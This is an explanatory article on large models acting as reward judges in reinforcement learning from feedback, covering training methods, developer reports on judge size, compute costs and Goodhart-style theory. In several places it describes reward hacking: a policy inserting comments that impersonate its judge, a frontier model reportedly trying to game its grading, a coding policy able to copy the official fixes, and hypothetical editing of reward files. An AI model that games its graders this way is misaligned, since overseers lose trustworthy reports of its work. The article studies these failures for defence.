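# Large Models as Automatic Graders in Reinforcement Learning from Feedback: Benefits, Reward Hacking and the Evidence on Judge Size

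## How a model is trained on another model's grades

In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, receives a numerical score for it, and changes so that it makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more often. Developers of language models use this method late in training, once a model can already predict text and follow instructions. For some tasks, a program can produce the score by comparing the answer to a sum with the right answer, or by running a test suite on a piece of code. A program can't check a poem, a summary or a letter of advice this way, and people can't grade every attempt fast enough to keep up with training, so developers usually have another model grade them.

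The model being trained is called the policy, and any model that grades its answers is called a judge. Some developers make the judge much larger than the policy, hoping that a larger judge will be less likely to give high grades to bad answers.

### The training loop

The loop, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays it out, has four steps:

1. The training program draws a prompt from a fixed collection, and the policy writes one or more answers. Chance plays a part in the writing, so two answers to the same prompt differ.
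2. The judge takes the prompt and an answer and returns a score.
3. The program usually subtracts a penalty from that score if the policy has drifted far from the model it started as.
4. An update shifts the policy's parameters so that answers with better than average scores become more probable and the others less.

Then the slightly changed policy writes the next batch. In symbols, the change to the parameters $\theta$ after an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is proportional to

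$$\Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$. The gradient gives the direction in which that answer becomes likelier, and $\Psi$, which comes from the judge's score, gives the sign and size of the step. Quality enters the formula nowhere else. If the judge overrates a bad answer, the update promotes it exactly as it would promote a good one.

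### What kind of model the judge is

The oldest type of grader is the reward model, a language model whose last layer has been changed to output a single number instead of predicting the next word. It is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the answer a person preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes contractors ranking four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

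To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that predicts the outcome of a comparison from the difference between two hidden strengths. If the reward model gives the chosen answer $y_c$ a score $r(x, y_c)$ and the rejected answer $y_r$ a score $r(x, y_r)$, the predicted probability of the person's choice is $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training minimizes the loss

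$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the chosen answer scores 2 points above the other, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the probability falls to 0.12 and the loss rises to about 2.13, so the fitting procedure makes a larger adjustment to correct the order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. A score therefore places an answer relative to others, by a standard the model has inferred from people's choices, and has no fixed meaning such as "correct".

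A generative reward model also learns from preference data but gives its verdict as text, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. Developers can also skip this training and prompt an existing language model to act as judge. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt that instructs the model to compare two answers, then give a short explanation and a verdict of A, B or tie. It also instructs the model to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, all of which can sway such judges.

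A rubric makes the prompted judge's task more definite by giving it a written list of criteria to check one by one, often drawn up separately for each prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Checking that the answer contains exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, is nearly objective. Another criterion, that the answer "conveys a sense of intrigue", is narrower than overall quality but still a matter of taste. Some rubrics weight the criteria, with negative weights for common mistakes.

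It isn't settled which type grades best. Lambert notes that generative reward models tend to score lower than scalar ones on reward-model benchmarks, but also that the leading general models have been trained so much in judging that most developers don't need to build their own judge.

### Human and AI feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the preferences that a reward model learns from. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model instead, either to label the pairs that train the reward model or to score the policy's answers directly. Much of the shift towards RLAIF is due to cost. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of a frontier model's judgment at less than a cent.

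Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the choices of those contractors 72.4% of the time and those of a group left out of the training data 69.6% of the time. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Random errors in the labels tend to cancel out over many examples, but a policy can learn a consistent error because it recurs across them.

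### The KL penalty and the update methods

The penalty in the third step of the loop rests on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure, in units called nats, of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. The quantity that training maximizes becomes

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the policy now writes with ten times its original probability costs about $2.3\beta$. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence. The idea is that a judge is most reliable on the sort of text it knows, so the policy should stay near it.

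Researchers disagree about how much protection the penalty gives. Lambert holds that a stronger penalty reduces the damage at a given KL divergence. But in experiments for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved, and that the penalty acted like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reported that the penalty did not prevent policies from exploiting judges that give a verdict without reasoning first. Many developers who train models on checkable reasoning problems now leave the penalty out.

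Four methods of using the judge's scores recur in the experiments on judge size.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits each update by no longer pushing an answer's probability once it has moved past a set margin in the desired direction. A second network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the answer, so that the update can respond to results that are better or worse than expected.

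Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) calculates credit without a value function. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's credit is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Online direct preference optimization (online DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers. In the version described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the policy generates several new answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a pair. The update then raises the probability of the higher-scoring answer relative to the lower-scoring one, with the starting policy as the reference. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a variant in which a prompted language model picks the better of two answers, so no numerical score is needed.

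Best-of-$n$ does not change the policy's parameters. The policy writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one the judge scores highest. The KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 nats for a thousand answers and 10 for sixty thousand. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence for a comparable gain, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize.

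### Reward hacking

All four methods search for answers that the judge scores highly. Reward hacking occurs when the search finds such answers by exploiting the judge's errors, without the answers getting better at the task. Despite the name, this doesn't require the model to intend to cheat.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gives an example simple enough to check by hand. Wang used GRPO to train a policy model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve school arithmetic problems. The judge was a prompted model with 7 billion parameters from the same family, Qwen2.5. Given the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, it classified the final answer as right or wrong by outputting "yes" or "no". The reward was based on how strongly the judge's output favoured "yes", on a scale from 0 to 1 calibrated on answers from before the training.

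In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The task was to find how many they drew altogether. At training step 57, the policy correctly calculated that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but it gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted the solution with a score of 0.82.

The answer is a clear and orderly solution with a slip in the last line, and it shows no sign of a trick such as strange strings of characters or flattery. Scoring it 0.82 is by itself just an error by the judge, but the update makes that error part of reward hacking. GRPO compares the solution with the seven others that the policy wrote for the same problem, and if 0.82 is above their average, fluent solutions of this kind become more probable whether or not they are correct. Over many steps, the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that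 the judge accepts, can rise substantially.

To see this happening, an experimenter needs a second measure to treat as the truth, called the gold standard. For arithmetic, it is the known answer. Elsewhere it may be human ratings or a fixed stronger model, and the conclusions are then only as reliable as those ratings or that model. Often the gold-standard score rises with the judge's score at first, then falls while the judge's score keeps rising, which is called overoptimization. The initial rise does not always happen. In Wang's runs, the judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy on new problems stayed flat or fell.

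Overoptimization resembles overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones, but Lambert distinguishes the two. An overoptimized policy may score as well with the judge on new prompts as on its training prompts. The problem is what the score measures, so testing on new prompts with the same judge would not reveal it.

### Training judge and outside rater

A large model can help with this problem in two roles. As a training judge, it supplies the scores that become the reward. As an outside rater, it does not contribute to the reward, and developers use it only to compare finished models, settings or checkpoints (saved copies of the policy from different points in a run). Google DeepMind's report *Gemma* (2024) describes both roles in one project, with a reward model as the training judge and a "high capacity model" as the outside rater.

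A model faces much stronger pressure as a training judge than as an outside rater. Thousands of updates push the policy towards whatever the training judge overrates. An outside rater only chooses among a handful of candidates, which is a much weaker form of selection, and it can reveal that a policy's rising reward no longer reflects real improvement. But if the rater overlooks the same mistakes as the training judge, as two models built alike may well do, it will approve the hacked policy too. Because the pressure differs, evidence that a large model works well as an outside rater is only weak evidence of how well it would work as the reward.

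### Size, accuracy and robustness

In claims that a "better" judge reduces hacking, "better" can mean larger, more accurate, or more robust. Size is the number of parameters. Accuracy on a fixed test is how often the judge gives the right verdict on a set of already marked answers. Robustness is how well the judge's scores keep tracking the gold standard while a policy trains against them.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is an average over answers written before training began, but training changes which answers the judge grades. For example, one judge might err on 50 of 1,000 test answers, all fluent solutions with a wrong final sum, while another errs on 100, with no pattern that a policy could learn. The first judge scores higher on the test, but during training the policy can learn to write fluent solutions with wrong sums almost every time. The first judge's error rate then rises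 towards 100%, while the second's stays near 10%. Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show where.

Size is an even less direct guide, since two models of equal size can differ in their training data, their instruction tuning and the mistakes they tend to miss. Wang found that policies came to fool three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from different model families, to widely different degrees. The first two properties still have some value as guides. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss, and found what they call weak evidence for this.

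The first question is whether a larger judge reduces reward hacking in training, and by how much. A harder question is whether how fast and how far a policy can exploit the judge depends on the judge's own ability, which Wang calls the judge account, or on its lead over the policy, the gap account. Most experiments can't separate the two, because enlarging the judge while the policy stays the same increases both its ability and its lead. Separating them requires several policies as well as several judges, in combinations where the lead is similar but the judges differ.

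Whether a judge's protection against reward hacking depends on its absolute ability or on its lead over the policy matters most to a developer whose policy is already its largest model. If it depends on absolute ability, a judge of the same size could work well enough, provided it is good in absolute terms, and would keep working as policies improve. If it depends on the lead, the developer has no such lead, and the protection weakens each time the policy improves.

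## What developers report about the size of their judges

Developers have trained policies against judges a thirtieth of the policy's size and against judges ten times its size. Most of what outsiders know about these choices comes from technical reports, the documents that companies publish alongside their models. These reports are good evidence of what a team did, and sometimes of why, but they are usually poor evidence of whether the choice helped. Showing that would take an ablation, in which the team repeats the training with only the judge changed, and teams rarely publish one.

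### A small judge at OpenAI, a large one at Google

For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters and graded all three with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. The largest policy had about 29 times as many parameters as its judge.

OpenAI used a small judge, although its researchers found that reward models with 175 billion parameters had the potential to predict people's choices better on comparisons held out of training. The larger models were less stable to train, which was a problem because OpenAI used the reward model as the starting point for PPO's value function. A judge and a value function of that size would also have made PPO require far more compute. In preliminary experiments, the small judges trained stably at many learning rates and "led to equally strong PPO models". Using the same judge for every policy also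 made it easier to see the effect of the policy's size.

OpenAI's remark about equally strong models is the closest it came to testing judge size. The remark suggests that size made little difference, but it deserves only modest weight because OpenAI gave no figures. The main result is firmer, and shows that a judge much smaller than the policy can still improve it. Human raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. Later experiments with weak judges tested this on problems with known answers. The result holds for one length of training, 256,000 answers under a KL penalty, and a longer run might have exposed errors in the judge that this one did not. One of OpenAI's reasons also no longer applies to developers who use GRPO, which has no value function to initialize.

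Google DeepMind used a large model only as an outside rater for its first Gemma models, which had 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. *Gemma* describes the rating procedure most fully for the supervised fine-tuning that came before reinforcement learning. The model under test and a baseline model answered the same held-out prompts, a program shuffled each pair of answers, and a larger model chose between them. The team wrote separate sets of prompts for instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety. Some raters generated reasoning before choosing or used rubrics.

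During reinforcement learning, the Gemma team used a large rater in the same kind of comparison to tune hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and reduce reward hacking. This probably helped the team spot settings that raised the reward model's score even though the rater no longer preferred the resulting answers to the baseline's. The team could then drop those settings or end the run sooner. People later evaluated the release candidates, and the larger Gemma model won 51.7% of comparisons against Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, on about 1,000 prompts. That figure reflects the whole training recipe, and there is no matching figure for a Gemma model tuned without the large rater.

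Later the same year, Google DeepMind enlarged the training judge itself. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a new reward model "an order of magnitude larger than the policy". The policies had 2.6 billion, 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. Taken literally, the phrase implies judges of roughly 26 billion, 90 billion and 270 billion parameters, but it does not specify whether each policy had its own judge.

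Gemma 2 did better than its predecessor on most benchmarks, but the larger reward model was only one of many changes. Google also oriented the reward model towards conversations of several turns, changed the network's design, and trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one. It published ablations of several changes, but none for the reward model. Imitating a larger model, for example, raised a small model's average on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. Google's choice is some evidence for large judges, since it suggests that engineers who could see internal results thought one was worth the extra compute. However, nobody outside Google can tell how large the benefit was or whether it came from less reward hacking.

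### NVIDIA's judges, 2025 to 2026

NVIDIA has described the judges for its Nemotron models in enough detail to follow its choices through four models. All four are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, so their size can be given as either total parameters or the smaller number active for any one token.

The first, from December 2025, has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. NVIDIA made its judge by training Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open model from Alibaba with 235 billion parameters and 22 billion active, into a generative reward model. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the judge reads a conversation and two candidate answers and reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both. It then gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second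 is far better).

NVIDIA trained the judge by reinforcement learning too, with the reward

$$R = -\big(|\Delta_1| + |\Delta_2| + |\Delta_r| + 10F\big).$$

Here $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the gaps between the judge's two helpfulness scores and the correct ones in the training data, $\Delta_r$ is the same gap for the ranking, and $F$ is 1 if the verdict breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. If the correct scores for two answers are 4 and 2 and the correct ranking is 2, a judge that outputs 5, 2 and 3 is off by one on the first score and by one on the ranking, so it receives −2. An unreadable verdict receives −10.

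Citing earlier papers, NVIDIA's developers write that they chose a generative reward model for this judge because such models generalize better than Bradley-Terry ones and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. They do not say why it needed 235 billion parameters. They also show that, as the judge trained, its scores rose on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two public tests for judges, and on an internal set. These gains in accuracy on fixed tests do not necessarily make the judge more robust.

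The Qwen model that NVIDIA used as its judge also wrote some of the chat answers on which NVIDIA first fine-tuned the policy. The policy had therefore already been trained to imitate its judge, and the two may share some errors even though they come from different companies. During training against the judge, the policy's responses grew rapidly, mostly in the reasoning before the final answer. The judge scored only the final answer, so a larger judge could not have prevented this growth. NVIDIA distinguishes the growth from reward hacking, because the policy was using more effort to earn better scores. It cut verbosity by 30% with a bonus for responses shorter than others to the same prompt.

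NVIDIA built the judge for its next model, which has 120 billion parameters, from the same Qwen model as before, so the judge was about twice the size of the model it graded, down from about eight times. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), this judge could also follow written principles, which the developers used to steer the policy on subjects such as safety and its own identity. They also used the judge for longer, throughout the main stage of reinforcement learning and again in a final stage devoted to human preferences. A related NVIDIA project, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), used a judge built from the same Qwen model.

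NVIDIA changed course with the third model, the largest of the family at 550 billion parameters, this time citing the judge's ability. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as policies grow, there is an "increasing tendency for them to exploit weaknesses in the reward model", particularly when the reward model is smaller or less capable. It adds that judges that reason before grading help, but that substantial failures remain. NVIDIA therefore built a new judge from a fine-tuned version of the 550-billion-parameter model itself and gave it more training data.

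This is the most direct statement from any of these developers that a weak judge makes hacking more likely, and it comes from people who had trained several policies against several judges. However, the observation is not quantified, and NVIDIA increased the judge's capacity and training data together, so even a measured improvement would not have isolated the effect of size. The wording also fits both competing accounts, because "smaller or less capable" could mean weaker than the policy, as the gap account requires, or weaker than other judges.

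In October 2026 NVIDIA trained a 120-billion-parameter policy against a new variant of the Ultra judge (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026), so the judge was again more than four times the size of the policy. The developers made two other changes. They compared every answer with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B, whereas earlier versions had compared the policy's answers with one another. They also averaged the scores on separate rubric items instead of using one overall score. Any of the three changes could have affected how easily the policy found the judge's errors.

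In this project, a specialist "teacher" trained most intensively against the judge. NVIDIA then had the released model write its own answers and trained it to imitate the word choices that this teacher, and other specialists in reasoning, vision and software, would make in them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar method, with a separate expert for each field and reward models "tailored to specific success criteria". Using several specialists limits how much of the final model's training depends on any one judge. It offers little protection if a specialist has already learned to exploit its judge, because the final model would learn to imitate the exploit.

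The table sets these choices side by side (B stands for billion parameters, counted in total).

| Source | Policy | Judge | Judge's job | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 1.3B, 6B and 175B | 6B | Training judge | Stable training, lower cost, equally strong policies in preliminary runs |
| *Gemma* | 2B and 7B | "High capacity model" | Outside rater | To tune settings and reduce reward hacking |
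| *Gemma 2* | 2.6B, 9B and 27B | About 10 times the policy | Training judge | None for the size |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 30B | 235B | Training judge | Generative judges generalize better, which reduces hacking |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 120B | 235B | Training judge | Principles allow control over safety and identity |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550B | 550B | Training judge for a chat specialist | Large policies exploit weaker judges |
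| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | 120B | 550B | Training judge for a chat specialist | The new variant reasons more briefly, so training is faster |

Four of the seven rows come from one company, which reused its own recipe, so they should not count as four independent pieces of evidence for large judges. The table also leaves out the many rewards that check something easier than open-ended quality. For example, NVIDIA used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another developer's model, to verify the policy's answers to mathematics and science problems. It ran tests for programming and used fixed rules, with no language model, for video questions.

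### What a large judge costs

A rough rule puts the cost of running a model at two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and the cost of training it at six. Take a policy with 7 billion parameters and a reward model with 70 billion. For each token of an answer:

- writing it costs the policy 14 billion operations;
- training the policy on it costs 42 billion;
- the frozen copy of the starting policy, needed for the KL penalty, costs 14 billion;
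- the judge reads it once, for 140 billion.

The total is 210 billion operations, and the judge accounts for two thirds. More generally, if the judge is $r$ times the size of the policy, its share is

$$\frac{r}{5+r}.$$

A judge the same size as the policy uses a sixth of the total compute, and one five times that size uses half. Replacing a judge of the policy's size with one ten times as large therefore multiplies the total by 2.5.

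OpenAI's objection to a large judge looks stronger by the same calculation, because PPO also had to train a value function as large as the judge. Together, the judge and value function add about 3% to the compute needed for a 175-billion-parameter policy if they have 6 billion parameters each, and double it if they have 175 billion each.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of active parameters determines the operation count. NVIDIA's first judge had 22 billion active parameters and the policy had 3 billion, a ratio of about seven. But a judge that compares answers in pairs has to process each answer more than once. NVIDIA sampled 16 answers to every prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. To save compute, it arranged the answers in a circle and compared each only with the next, which takes 16 comparisons. The judge therefore processed every answer twice, once in each position, which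 helps to offset judges' tendency to favour one position. Comparing all pairs would have meant processing each answer 15 times. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* returned to comparing all pairs to get a better training signal.

A generative judge also has to write out its reasoning. With 22 billion active parameters, it needs 44 trillion operations to write 1,000 tokens, and the circular scheme needs one verdict for every answer. By the rule above, each verdict takes as much compute as writing roughly 1,500 tokens with the small policy, training on them and running the frozen copy over them. This explains why NVIDIA later trained its 550-billion-parameter judge with a penalty on the length of its reasoning. The shorter reasoning may have made the judge easier to fool, but the developers report only the gain in speed.

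These counts only roughly indicate how much time and memory a judge needs. Chips process existing text more efficiently than they generate new text, so a reward model that outputs a single number takes less time than its share of operations suggests, and a judge that generates text takes more. Memory depends on total parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone of the 235-billion-parameter judge take up 470 gigabytes.

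Using a rater outside the training loop takes far fewer calls. NVIDIA's circular scheme calls the judge 2,048 times per training step of 128 prompts. Comparing 20 checkpoints with a baseline on 1,000 prompts would take 20,000 calls, about as many as ten training steps. The original Gemma arrangement could therefore use a very capable model at little expense, but only to choose between policies already trained with a weaker judge.

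A developer pays for a large judge only during training, because users run the policy without it. The expense is therefore easiest to justify when the policy is small and will answer many questions.

### When the policy is already the largest model

The developer of a small model can use a larger model as the judge. NVIDIA could grade its 30-billion-parameter policy with a model eight times the size, but when it trained its 550-billion-parameter policy, it had nothing larger of its own. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* compares the new model's performance with that of two larger open models, GLM-5.1, which has 754 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion. Both have fewer active parameters than NVIDIA's model, so it isn't obvious that either would have made a more capable judge, and NVIDIA doesn't say why it didn't use them.

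A company whose newest model is the most capable anywhere has no stronger model to use as its judge. It could train a larger one for that purpose, but it would then most want to improve the larger model, which would have no larger judge itself. The company can use its best model to grade all its smaller ones, as NVIDIA later did, but the best model's own judge can be at most its equal.

The result is usually some form of self-grading. NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter judge and the policy it graded were separate copies of the same fine-tuned model. Each had different further training, but they still had much of their learning in common. Kimi K2.6 graded its own output more directly when NVIDIA prepared data for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. It wrote worked examples of answering questions about videos. Where the final answer was free text, it also judged whether that answer matched the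 reference answer, and NVIDIA kept the example only if the model reported at least 90% confidence. The reference answer makes this much safer than asking a model whether its own essay is good. Without a reference, a self-grading model may favour its own style or miss its own mistakes, a bias that several studies have measured.

Developers in this position try to give the judge advantages other than size. NVIDIA trained its judge on human preference data, gave it time to reason and supplied written principles for it to apply. After each round of training, the team tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks, looked for weaknesses and collected new data to address them. Because the judge could follow new principles, the team could redirect it without retraining.

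Some reward hacking does not depend on how capable the judge is. When NVIDIA trained its software specialist, a program graded the policy's code repairs by running hidden tests on them. The policy could have passed by copying the official repair from the project's later history, so the developers deleted that history from the working copy and blocked commands that might download it again. The copied code would have worked, so a larger judge asked whether it worked would also have accepted it.

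Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that in rare cases during training the model tried to game its grading, which indicates that the problem persists in frontier models. This fits NVIDIA's remark about increasingly capable policies. But the report covers only one training run, and without a second run against a different judge, we can't tell whether a stronger grader would have made such attempts rarer or only harder to notice.

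## Theoretical reasons why a larger judge might help, and where they stop

The theoretical case for a larger judge starts from Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Here the regularity is that answers the judge scores highly are usually good, and training applies the pressure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways such a regularity can break: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A larger judge should help much more with some of these than with others.

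### Four ways a grade can mislead

Regressional effects come from noise. If a judge makes random errors when grading a pile of essays, the essay with the top grade is probably good, but it probably also benefited from an error in its favor. Its true quality therefore tends to be lower than its grade suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. A larger judge should reduce the effect to the extent that its grades are less noisy.

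Extremal effects occur when optimization pushes answers outside the range where the measure worked. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may reward length without limit, and the policy will keep adding words after they have stopped helping. Sometimes this happens because the judge has learned too simple a rule, such as a straight line fitted to the early part of a curve. A larger judge should help here, since it can fit a more complicated relation and has usually learned from more varied text. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the late decline in true quality in their simulations to extremal effects, and the part of their fitted curves that describes this decline shrank as the reward model grew.

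In other cases the relation changes at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. Wang's judges had such a boundary because they received only the first 1,500 characters of each solution. Wang also capped solutions at 256 tokens, so the cutoff probably mattered little. But a policy free to write at length could have put anything after that point, and a larger judge would have missed it too.

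The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general danger that strong optimization moves the policy towards kinds of answers that were rare in the judge's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. A larger judge trained on the same comparisons has no more examples of those answers, so any advantage has to come from what it learned before it was trained as a judge.

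Causal effects arise when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a judge may come to reward length even though, in this version of the example, extra words don't improve even answers of ordinary length. The policy then adds words that carry no information. A larger judge may be able to assess how informative an answer is and so rely less on length. But if the long answers in its training data were always the informative ones, it can't learn the difference from those data. The most direct causal effect is tampering with the measure, which Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate with a teacher who changes students' test scores. If a policy could edit the file that stores its rewards, the size of the judge would make no difference.

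Adversarial effects occur when an agent manipulates the measure to pursue its own goal. The usual example is a possibly untrue story that officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in grading. A policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The policy learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge. It did so in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all cases by 60%. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

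It is debatable whether that policy had a goal or simply repeated what earned reward. Either way, a considerably more capable judge would probably have detected such a crude trick. But a more capable policy might have found a subtler one, so how much a larger judge helps against adversarial effects may depend on how capable the policy is. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that the trends they found with judge size might not hold for strong enough models.

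### How much of a measured gain is real

For regressional effects, there is a formula for what a less noisy judge is worth. Let $X$ be the true quality of a candidate and $Z$ the judge's error, so that the judge's score is $X + Z$. If $X$ and $Z$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution, then

$$\text{expected true gain} = \text{measured gain} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)},$$

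where both gains are measured from the average candidate.

Suppose a developer trains policies with several hyperparameter settings and has an outside rater score the results. The best setting scores 2 points above the average. If the variance of the rater's errors equals the variance in true quality across settings, half of the measured gain is real, so the expected improvement is 1 point. With a better rater that has a quarter of that error variance, the real share is $1/(1+0.25)$, or 80%, and the same measured gain would mean an expected improvement of 1.6 points.

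However, the better rater improves the developer's choice by slightly less than that, because less luck usually means a lower winning score. Suppose the developer tries ten settings whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the true quality of the setting that the noisier rater ranks first is 1.1 points above the mean, compared with 1.4 for the better rater and 1.5 for a perfect one.

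A developer can also reduce noise by using more prompts. If the errors are independent across prompts, using four times as many cuts the noise variance to a quarter, and may cost less than using a rater ten times the size. A developer who knows the two variances can instead discount the measured gain by the formula. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in building AI systems, calls regressional effects the easiest kind to beat for this reason, and considers extremal effects harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases. Discounting corrects the developer's expectations, but it doesn't change which setting ranks first if the noise is equally large for all of them. Neither adding prompts nor discounting removes an error that recurs on every prompt, such as a preference for long answers.

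The formula also can't explain overoptimization. Gao and colleagues point out that if regressional effects were the only Goodhart effects, true quality would always rise with the judge's score, only more slowly. In their simulations, true quality eventually fell, so either the errors violated the formula's assumptions or other Goodhart effects contributed.

An important assumption is that very large scoring errors are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are more common. A policy can then reach an extremely high average score by writing a few wildly overrated answers, while being no better than the model it started as. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because the policy only has to change its behaviour rarely. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*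 (2024) finds a still worse case, in which the error has a heavier tail than true quality and the correlation between score and quality becomes negative among the top scores.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, true quality can keep rising as the KL penalty weakens. They found that the scores of two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, were mostly consistent with light tails, which is somewhat reassuring about ordinary reward models. However, they think real errors are probably not independent of quality, in which case the proof doesn't apply.

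### Choosing among runs and training on the scores

A result by Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, helps to put numbers on how much less pressure an outside rater is under than a training judge. They consider an analyst who looks at several noisy estimates and then picks one to report. On average, the chosen estimate is too high by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2I},$$

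where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise in each estimate and $I$ is the amount of information about the noise that goes into the choice. (The result requires light-tailed noise.) Picking the highest of $m$ estimates uses at most $\log m$ nats of information, so the limit is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$.

For 20 checkpoints, that is about $2.4\sigma$, and doubling the number of checkpoints raises it only to $2.7\sigma$. The noise $\sigma$ is also small because each checkpoint's score is an average over many prompts. With 1,000 prompts and independent errors, $\sigma$ is about a thirtieth of the typical error on a single answer, so choosing the best of the 20 checkpoints would overstate its quality by less than a tenth of that single-answer error.

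Training against a judge uses far more information about the judge's errors than having an outside rater score the candidates, which doesn't change any of them. Each of Wang's runs had 64 graded answers per step for at least 150 steps, or at least 9,600 grades in total, and every batch of grades changed the policy.

Weak selection can still do harm if one of the candidates already contains an exploit. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that the distance a policy has moved doesn't by itself determine its vulnerability, because a small change may reach an exploit near its starting behaviour. In a production system that Wahi cites, developers were revising a prompt instead of training the model. One revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not change the system's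 precision in identifying defects. Policies from reinforcement learning are especially likely to contain exploits, because each has already been through a whole training run that rewards exploiting a judge's errors.

### When the rater shares the training judge's errors

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how far an outside rater can be misled if its errors resemble the training judge's. Suppose the errors of the training judge and the outside rater are both normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, and have a correlation of $\rho$. If a policy learns to write answers that the training judge overrates by 2 points, and the answers are no better than before, the outside rater will overrate them by $2\rho$ points on average.

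If the errors are unrelated, the rater's scores show no gain, and the developer has good reason to suspect reward hacking. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the rater's scores rise by 1.6 points, and the developer would probably take this as confirmation from a second model, although nothing has improved. Testing on more prompts would only make the false result look more certain.

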